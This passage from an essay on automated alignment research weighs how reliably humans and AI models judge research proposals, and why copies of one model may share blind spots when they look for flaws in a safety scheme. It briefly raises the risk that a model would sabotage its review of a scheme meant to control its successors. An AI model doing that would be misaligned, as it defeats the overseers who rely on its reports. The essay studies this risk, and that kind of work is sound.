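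The human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable either. Researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and Baig and colleagues raised that figure by having them discuss their disagreements and keeping only the confident answers. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. All the proposals were for experiments, so the study didn't test whether a proposed definition of "agent" or "explanation" is harder to judge. It probably is, since there may be no result to imagine.

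*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside alignment when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas of machine learning. The models were better at identifying the directions researchers were working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers later pursued. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. These results give some reason to doubt that AI models will soon supply the missing concept in either theory.

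Researchers might also fail to notice when a machine's conceptual work is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks such as proofs, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers are bad at catching. The models also share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

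This limits what AI breakers can add to the case for a scheme. If a thousand copies of one model all fail to find a flaw, their failure is more like evidence from the 20 researchers who think alike than from the 20 who work independently. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage, but a developer couldn't ignore it when asking a model to look for flaws in a scheme meant to control that model's successors.

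Soares's estimate that theories of agency would need about a century assumed the pace of the 2010s. Machines could shorten that time a great deal if most of it would go into proving theorems, but much less, at their present level of judgment, if it would go into finding the right definitions. ARC is better placed to use machine labor now because it can run a proposed estimator on a small network and compare its estimate with the true value, whereas no such measurement shows whether a definition of agency is right. But ARC will need the same kind of judgment to decide what "mechanistic" should mean and what its detector should count as a catastrophe.
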